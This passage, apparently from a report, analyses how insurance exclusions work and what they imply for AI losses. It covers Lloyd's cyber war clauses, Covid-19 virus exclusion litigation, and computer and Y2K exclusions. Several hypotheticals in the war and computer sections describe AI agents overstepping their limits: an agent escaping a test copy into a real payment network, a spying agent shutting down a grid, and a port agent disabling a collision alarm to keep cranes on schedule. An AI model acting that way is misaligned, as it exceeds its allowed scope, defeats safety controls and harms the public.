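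A company with 40,000 disabled computers could therefore have waited a long time for a government to say who was behind the attack. Governments sometimes prefer not to name the attacker because they want to protect their sources or avoid a diplomatic quarrel, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Lloyds of London to exclude state backed cyber attacks from coverage* (2022).

*Moving towards clarity*, by the broker Marsh, describes the requirements for standalone cyber policies that Lloyd's issued on August 16, 2022, in Market Bulletin Y5381. From March 31, 2023, these policies had to exclude losses from war and from state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. The wording also had to state whether it applied to computers outside the affected state, set out a robust basis for attributing attacks to states, and define its key terms.

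Lloyd's later explained in *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024) why it had singled out states. A state may attack to stop another state from functioning, so its attacks may be designed to cause widespread failure. Lloyd's conceded that many state attacks don't cause losses across the whole market and that other attacks can. State involvement is therefore an imperfect sign that an attack will cause such losses.

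The association revised its clauses in January 2023. It dropped the rule suspending payment, along with a special exclusion for retaliatory attacks among seven named powers. Each clause now comes in an A version, with a paragraph on attribution, and a B version without one. All of them exclude war and cyber operations that form part of a war. They differ in how they treat other cyber operations by states:

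| Clause | State cyber operations excluded outside war | Lloyd's category |
|---|---|---|
| LMA 5564A/B | All | Type 1 |
| LMA 5565A/B | Those that seriously impair a state; special limits apply to the rest | Type 2 |
| LMA 5566A/B | Those that seriously impair a state | Type 2 |
| LMA 5567A/B | Those that seriously impair a state, except for their effects on computers outside it | Type 3 |

The Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023) would exclude even a small theft of data if a state had ordered it. The association's *War Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 2* (LMA 5565) leaves its special limits blank for the underwriter to fill in. It is easy to miss that a policy with these blanks left empty covers no state cyber operations at all. Lloyd's also accepts a Type 5 exclusion, which tests for a state's use of force in response and for broad damage to infrastructure.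 Insurers most commonly used LMA 5567, according to Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Cyber War Exclusions* (2023).

### LMA 5567A, step by step

Suppose hackers directed by a foreign government shut down card payments and bank transfers throughout Ireland for nine days. Their malware also disables the stock-control computers of a furniture chain with shops in Ireland and a warehouse in Belgium. The chain claims on a cyber policy containing LMA 5567A, the Lloyd's Market Association's revised *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*.

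The insurer first has to show that there was a "cyber operation", meaning the use of a computer system to disrupt, block or degrade another system, or to copy, remove, manipulate or destroy information. Copying information is enough, so espionage counts even if the state did not intend any damage.

The user must be a state, or someone acting at its direction or under its control. The 2021 version used the looser phrase "on behalf of". Hackers whom a government pays and instructs meet the new wording, but those it merely leaves alone because they attack foreigners probably do not. The hackers in the Irish example were acting under direction, though the insurer would have to prove it.

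Next, the operation must have made Ireland an "impacted state" by causing a major detrimental impact on the country's security or defence, or on its functioning through disruption to an essential service. An essential service is one needed to maintain the state's vital functions. The clause gives financial institutions, health services and utilities as examples.

The clause does not define "major detrimental impact", even though Lloyd's requires definitions of key terms. Bradley's *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd's Market Association* (2022) identifies the same gap in the original versions. Nine days without electronic payments would surely qualify and twenty minutes would not, but the clause sets no threshold in hours, people or euros. An insurer could reasonably argue that a month-long shutdown of one region's hospitals qualifies, and the policyholder could just as reasonably argue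 that it does not.

The clause has another weakness if the policyholder provides an essential service. An attack on a national grid operator could impair the whole country and so remove the operator's own cover, even if no other customer of the insurer made a claim. Notes from the Lloyd's Market Association list several variants that fix this. In some AIG wordings, the exclusion does not apply when the attack affects only the policyholder, and a Marsh wording extends this exception to attacks that affect only one provider of essential services.

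Finally, the write-back restores cover for effects on computers physically outside the impacted state, whether the policyholder or its service provider uses them. An adjuster can usually find out where those computers are. The chain's Belgian warehouse therefore stays covered, but its Irish shops do not if their computers are in Ireland. If the shops' stock system runs on a rented server in Frankfurt, the loss from its failure appears to be covered, even though the affected customers are in Dublin.

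If Ukraine had been an impacted state in 2017, the write-back in LMA 5567A would have kept Merck's machines outside Ukraine covered. LMA 5566A, the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 3*, has no write-back and would have excluded all of Merck's machines.

But the write-back does not apply to a cyber operation that is part of a war. Russian-backed forces were fighting in eastern Ukraine when NotPetya spread, so an insurer could have argued that the malware was part of that war and tried to exclude Merck's losses worldwide. The parties would then have argued about the attack's connection with armed conflict, much as they did in New Jersey. Some insurers had used wordings that preserved cover outside the warring states. Lloyd's stopped its syndicates from using those wordings from January 2025, and anyone selling that cover at Lloyd's must now grant it expressly.

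### What the attribution paragraph adds

The A versions have an attribution paragraph because Y5381 called for an agreed basis for attribution. That paragraph commits both sides to considering the "objectively reasonable evidence" available to them, which may include a government's official finding. The insurer keeps the burden of proof. The paragraph names nobody to settle a disagreement and sets no deadline.

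LMA 5567B, the version of the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2023) without that paragraph, has the same trigger. The insurer must still prove under the ordinary rules of evidence that a state was involved. Leaving the paragraph out probably suits parties who see little benefit in a procedure that ends without a decision. Insurers using a B version must explain to Lloyd's how they expect to deal with attribution, but the clause gives the policyholder no right to see that explanation.

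The impairment test that most of the clauses share matters more than the choice between A and B. Merck's insurers had to prove that the attack was hostile. Under LMA 5567A, an insurer has to prove how badly the attack damaged a country's services or security, which is much easier to observe than the attacker's intentions. This answers Bateman's objection about hostility. It also answers most of his objection about breadth, because ordinary state espionage and sabotage stay covered.

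His other objections remain. The insurer still has to identify the attackers and connect them to a state. If a criminal gang acting for itself had stopped the Irish payments, the exclusion would not apply, even though the insurers' losses would be the same. Under the new clauses, the amount of harm an attack did to a state matters only after another state is shown to be behind it. Bateman's catastrophe exclusion would not depend on who the attacker was.

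### Attribution when AI agents do the hacking

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Many attackers now use AI agents, systems that choose and carry out a series of steps by themselves. Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that attackers run these agents with software built for security testing. They combine it with cheap open models, whose files anyone can download, or with access bought from illegal resellers.

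The agency found that the agents exploit familiar weaknesses and use tools that a typical attacker could already obtain. Their advantages are speed, persistence and low cost. But they are noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily, at least for now.

Investigators can detect an attack without learning who ordered it. The most prominent tool, Artex, is popular with both criminals and state-sponsored groups, according to an FBI warning. Investigators have traditionally told groups apart partly by their habits, such as the order of their steps and the mistakes they make. When an agent chooses the steps, many of those habits may come from the software, and two unrelated attackers may leave similar traces. An attacker who runs an open model on private hardware leaves no account records with an AI company. When a company does keep records, a reseller can hide the real customer from it.

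But attribution doesn't depend only on these traces. Somebody in a government still has to order the attack, and intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit informants. British officials evidently still attribute attacks. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that it had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting ecosystem in the year to May 2026, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Officials believed about 75% were linked to states. That period ended before the autumn rise, and "linked to" is weaker than the direction or control that LMA 5567A requires.

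The impairment test eases the attribution problem somewhat. Under LMA 5567A, an insurer outside wartime needs attribution only for attacks that seriously harm a country, and governments have the strongest reasons to investigate those and announce what they find. Under LMA 5564A, it would need attribution for every state attack it wanted to exclude, however small. If cheap AI agents produce thousands of small attacks that look alike, attributing each one would be hopeless.

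### Hostile acts without a human

An AI system may also do damage that nobody ordered. Suppose an intelligence service sends an AI agent to copy files from a foreign power company, and the agent unexpectedly shuts down the national grid. LMA 5567A would probably apply, because a state used a computer system to copy information and that use seriously harmed a country. The insurer would not have to prove that anyone wanted a blackout, just as nobody had to show that the crew of the aircraft near Saigon meant to burn down a milk plant.

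The result changes if no state is involved. Suppose a software company tests an agent on a copy of a payment network, and the agent gets into the real network and stops card payments across a country for a week. The country is impaired, but nobody acted for a state, so there was no "cyber operation" and the clause leaves the losses covered.

The older wording wouldn't help the insurer either. The *Merck* judges cited a decision that war exclusions did not apply to rockets fired from Gaza by Hamas, because Hamas was not acting as a sovereign government. The same reasoning would put a private company's software outside a war exclusion. Merck's policies also excluded the acts of a government's "agent", meaning someone who acts on the government's behalf, but an AI agent is called that only because it can take actions.

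An insurer might argue that an AI system was itself hostile if it set out to cause harm. The insurer would then need to prove that a machine had something like ill will, and the *Merck* judges did not accept ill will as sufficient even in a government. A war exclusion can therefore apply to an AI system that a state uses as a weapon or for spying, but not to one that causes a catastrophe without any state's involvement.

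### Measuring the war exclusion against the four requirements

A nationwide failure of payments or electricity is easy to observe. Even an adjuster handling one bakery's claim can learn from the news that the whole country lost power. An AI exclusion could use this part of the trigger. The state's role in an attack is much harder to observe, because the people who know about it have strong reasons to hide it.

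The war exclusion's weakest point is the difficulty of proving, when a claim is made, that it applies. Merck's insurers took nearly fourteen months to deny its claim based on Kroll's findings, and the parties were still disputing attribution years later. The A versions of the new clauses specify what evidence the parties should consider, but they cannot require a government to publish it.

LMA 5567A leaves most ordinary losses covered, including those from crime, faulty updates and the great majority of state attacks. It may leave too much covered for an insurer worried about many losses from one event, because the exclusion depends on harm to a country, not harm to insurers. NotPetya produced about $3 billion in insured losses without, in Bateman's judgment, disrupting services critical to society. An AI failure could cost 100,000 businesses $50,000 each, or $5 billion in total, without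 closing any hospital or power station.

Lloyd's requires this kind of exclusion, so its regulatory position is secure in that market, but it is less certain that courts will uphold it. The Lloyd's Market Association states on its *Cyber war clauses* web page that it gives no advice on whether the wordings will be effective as exclusions. Allens' *Insurance in a time of cyber war* (2022) warned that their undefined terms could lead to disputes. A New Jersey court that followed *Merck* would probably resolve real doubt about "major detrimental impact" in the policyholder's favour. Insurers who want to exclude only the very largest attacks may find that tolerable, but they will learn where the threshold lies only by refusing a claim and defending the refusal in court.

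## Virus and disease exclusions in the Covid-19 litigation

Infectious disease resembles AI more closely than radiation or war does. It spreads among businesses that have little else in common, and much of the financial damage comes from the decisions people make in response. American insurers had been using virus exclusions for about thirteen years when governments closed shops and restaurants in March 2020, and roughly two thousand lawsuits followed.

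### An organism, a disease or a fear

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts policy forms for insurers, wrote the standard American virus exclusion, CP 01 40 07 06. Podoshen (2006) announced in *New Endorsements Filed to Address Exclusion of Loss Due to Virus* that ISO had submitted it to the states. The exclusion applies to loss "caused by or resulting from" a virus, a bacterium or a similar organism, provided that the organism makes people ill or is "capable of inducing" illness or physical distress.

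An organism that could make somebody ill triggers the exclusion, even if nobody falls ill. The form applies the exclusion to every part of the policy, including cover for lost income and "civil authority" cover, which can pay when an official order keeps people away from the premises.

The London clause for property policies, LMA 5393, is the Lloyd's Market Association's *Communicable Disease Endorsement* (2020). It dates from March 25, 2020, two days after the British government told people to stay at home. It excludes loss "arising out of, attributable to, or occurring concurrently or in any sequence with" a disease that some substance or agent can transmit from one organism to another. This causal link is much wider than ISO's. The definition covers diseases that threaten the value or use of insured property as well as those that threaten people, so an infection of cattle or crops could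 count.

LMA 5393 has a second trigger, the "fear or threat (whether actual or perceived)" of a communicable disease. If a false rumour of measles empties a hotel, the insurer can rely on the clause even if nobody was ill. An AI exclusion with the same wording could exclude a hospital's losses from switching off its scheduling software after a mistaken warning about the model behind it.

It can also matter whether an exclusion names an organism or a disease. People usually catch Legionnaires' disease by breathing in droplets from a contaminated water system, and hardly ever from each other. CP 01 40 applies once a laboratory identifies Legionella bacteria in a hotel's pipes. Under LMA 5393, the hotel could at least argue that the disease does not pass between organisms in the way the definition requires.

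### What the tracker counted

Baker (2021), in *Second intermediate state court decision released today*, reported that an appeals court ruled against the Nail Nook, an Ohio salon, because it found the virus exclusion in the salon's policy clear and unambiguous. The exclusion was enough to decide the case, but the judges added that the salon could not prove physical loss either.

Tom Baker, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, runs the Covid Coverage Litigation Tracker, a database of these lawsuits. Its early figures concern motions to dismiss, in which an insurer asks the judge to end a case before anyone hears evidence. On October 29, 2020, the count stood as follows:

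| Insurer's motion to dismiss | Policy with a virus exclusion | Policy without one |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | 24 | 7 |
| Denied | 5 | 9 |

Insurers had won 83% of these motions when the policy contained a virus exclusion and 44% when it did not. The gap is large, though it comes from only 45 rulings, and denying such a motion only lets the case continue.

Baker thought the virus exclusion also worked indirectly. A restaurant has a better argument for physical loss if it alleges that the virus was on its tables and in its air, but if its policy excludes viruses, that allegation helps the insurer show that the exclusion applies.

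Virus exclusions also seem to have discouraged policyholders from trying again after a dismissal. By March 2021 the tracker listed 30 cases in which a judge had dismissed the claim but allowed the policyholder to rewrite it. Nine of the eleven policyholders without a virus exclusion had rewritten their claims, compared with five of the nineteen with one (Bender 2021, *Update on Dismissals Without Prejudice*).

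After nearly 500 cases, policyholders had survived 23 motions to dismiss under policies with a virus exclusion and 30 under policies without one, according to *The Pandemic vs. the Policyholder*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. A court brief by California Pizza Kitchen and other businesses (2023) put the share of policies with such exclusions at more than 82%. If the litigated policies were roughly typical, the fewer than 18% without a virus exclusion accounted for 30 of the 53 motions that policyholders survived.

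Some exclusions failed because of their wording. A Florida gynaecology practice's policy exclusion listed viruses alongside fungi, wet rot, dry rot and bacteria. Judge Anne Conway thought Covid-19 did not fit with the other pollutants in the policy and found the exclusion too imprecise (Insurance Journal, *Insurers Winning Most, But Not All, COVID-19 Business Interruption Lawsuits*, 2020).

In a New Hampshire case about a group of hotels, most of the cover excluded "microorganisms" and defined them with a list that left out viruses. The trial judge ruled against those insurers and in favour of Axis, whose exclusion contained the word "virus". The state's Supreme Court later ruled for the other insurers because there had been no physical loss. An AI exclusion that listed chatbots, image generators and neural networks could fail in the same way as the microorganism exclusions did at trial if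 a loss came from a system built on another technique.

### Losing before the exclusion mattered

American property policies generally pay for lost income only if "direct physical loss or damage" to property interrupts the business. Most policyholders could not prove this, so their claims failed whether or not the policy had a virus exclusion.

Insurers won over 95% of 570 federal rulings on motions to dismiss and over 76% of 176 state rulings, according to tracker figures in JD Supra's *COVID-19 Business Interruption Coverage Litigation*. They won most of these rulings because courts found no physical loss. Hauser (2021), in *State courts not jumping on the federal bandwagon*, described the majority rule in federal trial courts, which requires a tangible alteration that routine cleaning cannot fix. A virus that a restaurant can wipe off its tables does not meet that requirement.

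The Erie insurance group's policies usually had no virus exclusion, so its cases show how far insurers could rely on this rule alone. In *In re Erie COVID-19 Business Interruption Protection Insurance Litigation*, a federal judge considered 32 lawsuits together and granted the motion to dismiss.

Stempel and Knutsen (2021) argued that judges were too quick to decide the meaning of "physical loss" as a matter of law, and that policyholders deserved a chance to argue the point at trial. Few of the highest state courts agreed. Aylward (2023) counted eight that had ruled by the end of 2022 that loss of use was not physical loss. In 2023, Vermont's was still the only one that had sided with a policyholder, according to Elliott Greenleaf's *Pa. Supreme Court To Take Up COVID-19 Coverage Cases*. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that Pennsylvania's high court ruled against a dentist in 2024 and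 that a federal judge then dismissed claims by the Philadelphia 76ers and Eagles.

In two cases decided on the same day in December 2024, North Carolina's Supreme Court disagreed with most courts and accepted that closure orders could cause physical loss. A group of restaurants therefore won, because their policies had no virus exclusions. Cato, a clothing retailer, lost because its policy excluded contamination by viruses. The two rulings are probably the clearest evidence of what a virus exclusion does once a court accepts that closure orders can cause physical loss.

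Insurers could make the same mistake with an AI exclusion by crediting it for cases they would have won without it. If an AI ordering service goes down and a shop cannot take orders for a week, nothing in the shop is physically damaged, so its property insurer may owe nothing whether or not the policy has an AI exclusion. Cyber and professional liability policies do not usually require physical damage, so insurers would have to rely on the exclusion alone to defeat a claim under them.

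### Blaming the closure orders

Many policyholders argued that a virus exclusion did not apply because the government, not the virus, had closed their businesses. The argument has some merit, since even a restaurant that no infected person had ever entered had to close.

Judges mostly rejected the argument that a virus exclusion should not extend to a pandemic. The owner of a Philadelphia delicatessen made this argument, but Judge Gerald McHugh found that the virus led to the closure orders, which in turn caused the deli's losses, according to HarrisMartin's *Virus Exclusion Applies to Deli’s COVID-19 Losses Pa. Federal Judge Rules* (2021).

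Judge Jeffrey Schmehl relied more on the wording when he dismissed a claim by a group of car dealerships. HarrisMartin's *Virus Exclusion Defeats Pa. Auto Dealerships’ Bid for COVID-19 Coverage* (2021) reported that he noted the exclusion expressly applied to interruption by civil authority. Civil authority cover exists only for official orders, so the drafters must have expected an order to come between a virus and a loss. The plaintiffs in the Erie litigation blamed both the virus and the orders, according to Carrier Management, and the judge in that case found that they had not plausibly alleged physical harm from either.

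A drafter can also address the argument directly. For example, NZI's *Communicable Disease Exclusion*, a New Zealand wording, excludes loss from "action taken to control or prevent or suppress" a disease. It also uses a list of organisms from the country's Biosecurity Act, much as nuclear exclusions use definitions written by Congress.

The same dispute would arise over AI whenever a human decision comes between the model's output and the loss. If a regulator ordered every bank to switch off a faulty model, customers who then could not pay their suppliers would blame the order. An insurer could cite the Covid cases in reply, and it could prove the link between the model and the order fairly easily because the order would presumably name the model, as the closure orders named the disease. Most decisions leave no such record. An accounts clerk who approves a fraudulent invoice after reading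 an AI summary may not remember whether the summary influenced the decision.

### One case among thousands

In Britain the argument was mainly about what policies covered, because many expressly insured against disease. The Financial Conduct Authority brought a test case on behalf of policyholders, *FCA v Arch*, which could affect an estimated 370,000 of them. One typical policy, from Royal & Sun Alliance (RSA), covered business interruption following any occurrence of a notifiable disease (one that doctors must report to the authorities) within 25 miles of the premises.

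The insurers argued that the local cases had not caused the loss, because the government had responded to the whole epidemic and would have imposed the same restrictions even if nobody within 25 miles of a particular pub had been ill.

Hamblen and Leggatt (2021) gave the UK Supreme Court's main judgment in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others*. They agreed with the insurers that each person's illness was a separate occurrence and that the policy covered only illnesses within the specified radius. But the government had acted on information about all the cases in the country, and no single case was necessary or sufficient for its decision. The judges therefore treated every case as an equal cause of the national measures.

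In FCA v Arch, the UK Supreme Court compared the individual Covid-19 cases that together led to government restrictions to twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No individual's push was necessary, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody caused the fall.

One insurer suggested comparing all the cases within the radius with those outside it. The judges considered this unworkable because the policy gave no way to decide whether the local share had to be 40%, 30% or something else. According to the UK Supreme Court's *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), a policyholder needed only to show at least one case within the radius when the government acted. The Court of Appeal (2024) took the same approach to policies that covered disease only at the premises.

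This reasoning helped policyholders because disease was an insured cause. It could hurt them where the policy excludes one of the causes, because under *Wayne Tank* the exclusion usually prevails. The law firm Fenchurch Law notes that courts used to avoid this problem by rarely finding more than one proximate, or effective, cause of a loss, and that *Arch* may lead them to find multiple causes more often.

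Suppose a central bank suspends instant payments for two days after discovering 5,000 fraudulent transfers, 40 made by AI agents and the rest by people. A bakery claims for its lost sales under a policy that covers payment outages but excludes those caused by AI. If each transfer was an equal cause of the suspension, the insurer could reject the whole claim because of the 40 AI transfers. The central bank's decision to suspend payments probably would not break the causal chain, because *Arch* also holds that human actions generally do so only if they are wholly unreasonable or erratic.

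The judges in *Arch* treated causation as a question of what the particular policy meant, and they looked for a reading that made commercial sense to a small business. Few bakers would expect to lose all their cover because of less than 1% of the transfers, so a court might well refuse to read an exclusion that way. A drafter could settle the matter by stating how large a part AI must play, but somebody would then have to measure that part, which the judges thought unworkable for disease.

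### Milk, water pipes and page 93

Concern about a pandemic prompted ISO's exclusion, but the examples in Podoshen's circular start with listeria growing in milk, followed by rotavirus, SARS, influenza, Legionella and anthrax. Insurance Journal (2006) reported that the American Association of Insurance Services, which also drafts forms, developed a similar exclusion because of avian flu and included listeria and Legionella in it. The same exclusion therefore applies whether a dairy discards one contaminated batch or closes in a pandemic.

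ISO maintained that property policies had not paid for contamination of this kind. Yet its new form also deleted the word "bacteria" from an existing provision that gave limited cover for fungus, rot and bacteria. An exclusion that insurers wanted because of pandemics therefore also removed, at least on paper, some cover for everyday bacterial problems.

Write-backs and separate extensions can restore coverage for the ordinary losses. CP 01 40 leaves fungus and rot to another exclusion with its own terms, and the small-business version, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion of Loss Due to Virus or Bacteria* (2006), has a separate paragraph for exceptions. Some restaurants buy a food contamination endorsement. The National Law Review described a dispute over a policy with both such an endorsement and a virus exclusion. The insurer argued that the endorsement did not apply because the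 restaurant had not alleged food poisoning.

RSA's British policy expressly covered food poisoning and the discovery at the premises of an organism likely to cause a notifiable disease. This wording works because insurers know what an ordinary infection looks like and can name it. A write-back for ordinary AI losses would need a comparable description of an ordinary AI failure.

RSA also tried to separate catastrophic losses from ordinary ones. The last page of its 93-page policy had a general exclusion for contamination and pollution, which listed "epidemic and disease" among the excluded causes. RSA conceded that the word "disease" could not cancel the disease cover on page 38. But it argued that "epidemic" could still have some effect, so that the policy would cover isolated cases and exclude those that were part of an epidemic.

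Hamblen and Leggatt rejected this argument because no ordinary policyholder would expect to find such an important limit in the middle of a pollution clause at the back of the document. They did not hold that an insurer could never exclude epidemics while covering isolated cases. Elsewhere in the judgment, they remarked that a policy covering an "outbreak" would create obvious problems, because someone would have to decide which cases belonged to the same outbreak. An exclusion for a "widespread AI failure" would raise a similar question about which failures to group together.

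### Disease exclusions and the four requirements

A laboratory test makes a virus easy to identify, regardless of who carried it or how the government responded. The insurer and the policyholder can send samples to different laboratories and expect the same result. Viruses and AI can both spread widely and cause losses through human decisions, but the most important difference is that a line of code or a paragraph of advice may carry no mark of the model that produced it. The exclusion in LMA 5393 can also be triggered by fear, which a laboratory test cannot detect.

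American insurers rarely had trouble proving that the virus caused a loss, because policyholders usually blamed the pandemic in their own complaints. Proof would have been harder if each insurer had needed to find the virus on the premises months later. An AI exclusion might be similarly easy to apply after a failure that made the news, because businesses would name the model in their claims. After a less publicized failure, the policyholder may not know that AI was involved, and the insurer would have to find out.

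CP 01 40, a standard endorsement excluding loss from viruses and bacteria, is broad enough to exclude ordinary losses too, unless a write-back or separate endorsement restores that cover. This matters much more to a dairy, where bacterial contamination is an ordinary business risk, than to an accountant. A similarly broad AI exclusion would remove cover for ordinary losses at businesses that use AI routinely, whereas a nuclear exclusion removes little cover that a business such as a bakery needs.

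American courts have generally enforced exclusions that name viruses plainly, even when the results were harsh. Some policyholders argued that insurers should not be allowed to rely on the virus exclusion because ISO had misled regulators in 2006 by presenting it as a mere clarification. Courts applying Texas law have rejected that theory, according to Gfeller Laurie. But a judge in a case brought by a business called Ridley Park wanted the facts resolved before ruling on it, as the National Law Review's *Policyholders Pump Out Another COVID-19 Litigation Victory* reported. An insurer that tells a regulator its AI exclusion merely clarifies existing cover can expect policyholders to cite that filing in court after a large loss.

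## Computer exclusions and the ordinary software failure

Insurers began excluding computer losses in earnest in the late 1990s, when almost every business they covered depended on computers. AI now poses much the same problem, because customers expect cover for most of what goes wrong with a technology they use every day. Some early computer clauses excluded a single fault, and others excluded harmful uses of computers. Later clauses excluded nearly every error and outage, and some recent ones depend on the number of victims.

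### A fault with a date

Many older programs stored the year as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. CMS's *Issues for Reinsurers* warned that nobody could quantify the exposure, because electronics were widespread, experts disagreed about how many companies would fix their systems in time, and there were no past claims to study.

Insurers responded by excluding one specific computer error. A liability endorsement from MOFB Insurance, an American insurer, excludes harm due to the "inability to correctly recognize, process, distinguish, interpret or accept the year 2000". It also excludes faulty advice and repairs intended to fix the problem, so a failed fix does not restore cover. The Insurance Services Office's property version applied to other people's computers as well as the policyholder's, and most state insurance departments approved it, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Law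 Bulletin*.

An engineer could test for the Year 2000 date fault by setting a computer's clock forward. If a payroll program crashed in March 2000 for some other reason, the exclusion did not apply. Insurers could therefore define a narrow trigger even though computers were widely used.

Insurance covers only accidental loss, and everyone knew the year 2000 was coming, so some people doubted that insurers needed the Y2K exclusion. Cozen O'Connor's *Y2K the First Party Property Perspective* answered that knowing the date did not make a loss certain. By the same reasoning, a loss is not certain just because a company knows its AI model sometimes invents figures.

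Some date-recognition exclusions extend beyond the change to the year 2000. The aviation clause AVN 2000A, in AXA's *Date Recognition Exclusion Clause* (2003), applies to failures to process date or time data "in connection with any change of year, date or time". An airport's AI rostering tool that mishandled the change to summer time could trigger it. One part of EFU Insurance's *Electronic Date Recognition Endorsement* concerns any date after December 31, 1998, which now includes every date a business is likely to enter.

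The feared wave of losses never came, so no catastrophe tested these clauses. AI has no single known fault that an exclusion could name. Hallucination, meaning plausible but false output from a model, is perhaps the closest, but an engineer cannot find it by changing a computer's clock, as was possible with the year-2000 fault.

### A computer as a weapon

Marine insurers have long used CL 380, the International Underwriting Association's *Institute Cyber Attack Exclusion Clause* (2003). It excludes loss that arises from the use of a computer, program or virus "as a means for inflicting harm". The insurer does not have to identify the attacker or show that a state was involved, as it would under a cyber war clause. The clause also does not require that anyone meant to harm the policyholder, so it could apply to a shipping company infected by malware aimed at somebody else.

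CL 380 has a write-back for policies that cover war or terrorism, which restores cover for losses from the use of computers in a weapon's launch, guidance or firing system. Without the write-back, a war policy might not pay for a ship hit by a guided missile.

CL 380 excludes losses caused by using a computer to inflict harm. It would exclude the loss if criminals took over a ship's AI navigation system and ran the ship aground, but not if the system steered the ship onto a reef by mistake. Now suppose a port tells an AI agent to keep its cranes on schedule, the agent disables a collision alarm that keeps stopping them, and two cranes collide. Nobody used the system to inflict harm, since the port was using it to move containers. The insurer would have to argue that the agent itself had a harmful purpose, which would be about as hard as proving that software was hostile under a war exclusion.

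In July 2018 panellists at a London conference said that Lloyd's and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British insurers' finances, were pressing to extend the CL 380 exclusion to non-malicious events, according to Insurance Marine News' *Marine cyber threat causing problems for t's & c's* (2018). The broker BMS's *London Market Cyber Exclusions* (2020) noted disagreement about whether the clause already excluded accidents.

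One of the replacements, LMA 5403, answers that question. The Swedish Club's *Marine Cyber Endorsement* (2019) keeps the old trigger and adds a second paragraph, which says that using a computer for any other purpose does not reduce the cover. That paragraph suggests that accidents are not excluded, although BMS described LMA 5403 as excluding them too. It is the closest thing in the marine clauses to a write-back for ordinary software failure, and it works because the drafters could describe ordinary failure as computer use without a harmful purpose.

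### Errors, outages and fires

The Lloyd's Market Association published two property clauses on November 11, 2019, that drop the requirement of a harmful purpose. One of them, the *Property Cyber and Data Endorsement* (LMA 5400), distinguishes a "cyber act" from a "cyber incident". A cyber act is an unauthorised, malicious or criminal act involving a computer system, or the threat or hoax of such an act. A cyber incident is an error or omission in using or operating a computer system, or a system's partial or total failure. The clause excludes loss from either, whatever else contributed to the loss.

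A write-back then restores cover for physical damage from a fire or explosion that directly results from a cyber incident, unless a cyber act was involved. LMA 5401, the Lloyd's Market Association's *Property Cyber and Data Exclusion*, uses the same definitions but has no write-back.

The International Underwriting Association produced a still broader clause, IUA 01-081. As reproduced in Hinshaw's *Insurers Take Steps to Reduce Silent Cyber Exposure* (2020), it excludes any loss directly or indirectly caused by "the use or operation of any Computer System", so it applies even if nothing goes wrong with the computer.

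Suppose a pottery factory has a computer-controlled kiln and sprinklers, and its policy otherwise covers fire and water damage. The clauses would probably treat four accidents as follows:

| Accident | CL 380 | LMA 5400 | LMA 5401 | IUA 01-081 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kiln works properly but ignites rags left beside it | Covered | Covered | Covered | Arguably excluded |
| A controller error overheats the kiln and starts a fire | Covered | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |
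| A controller error opens the sprinklers and floods the factory | Covered | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Malware overheats the kiln and starts a fire | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

Under LMA 5400, a factory is insured if a software error causes a fire but not if the same error causes a flood. Cover for the fire also depends on whether error or malware caused it, and the fire may destroy the controller that could show which. Two older property clauses, NMA 2914 and 2915, avoided that question by restoring cover for fire and explosion even when a virus caused them. BMS warned that under the new clauses companies could have no cover for a large fire after a cyberattack unless they bought it separately.

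AI fits awkwardly into the definition of a cyber incident. If the kiln's model recommends a temperature that is too high and a worker accepts it, the factory could argue that the system did not fail because it ran as designed. The insurer could reply that following a bad recommendation is an "error" involving the use of a computer. The insurer probably has the better argument, since the clause does not require a technical fault, and it would not need that argument under IUA 01-081.

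Drafters can be more selective by excluding specific kinds of computer failure. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Published LMA Model Cyber Clauses* (2026), a table dated March 2026, lists separate motor exclusions for viruses and ransomware, lost data, and software updates. The software update exclusion, LMA 5442, treats an update as a separate peril. A drafter could also name faulty updates in a write-back, to keep them covered when an AI exclusion would otherwise apply.

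### A computer system that includes AI

LMA 5400 and 5401 define a computer system as "any computer, hardware, software, communications system, electronic device", and also include servers, the cloud and microcontrollers. The system can belong to the policyholder "or any other party", so the definition covers a model that another company runs in its own data centre.

Tom Hughes, director of underwriting at the International Underwriting Association, told a conference in June 2026 that common definitions of this kind were "certain [to] encompass generative AI in the way that we're using it today" (Insurance Times, 2026). He was discussing cyber policies, where the definition can create cover that the insurer never priced, whereas a similar definition in a property exclusion removes cover.

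The qualification about how people use AI today leaves some room for future technology, but perhaps not much. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes a Lloyd's Market Association study that defines AI as "software that is automated" and that produces outputs from a statistical model, and the exclusion already lists software. A trained model does nothing until a computer runs it, which would weaken any objection from a policyholder that the model is just a file of numbers.

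Some AI losses may therefore already be excluded by general policy wording that doesn't mention AI. If the pottery factory's sprinklers run on an AI model and flood the building by mistake, a property insurer that used LMA 5401 in 2019 can refuse the claim in 2026, so that part of the silent AI problem is already settled.

The factory's cyber policy may not cover the damage either. The Beazley (2021) cyber form insures lost income after a system failure but excludes property damage. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) describes a similar gap in liability cover. Cyber policies mainly cover data breaches, network interruptions and privacy claims, while AI can also harm people through biased decisions or bad professional advice.

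The computer exclusions could also complicate the newer AI ones. If an insurer adds an AI exclusion to a policy that already contains LMA 5401, a policyholder might argue that the insurer can't have thought the older clause applied to AI. Iso-Tex made a similar argument about its nuclear exclusions, but the court refused to look outside wording it considered clear.

### Failures of shared infrastructure

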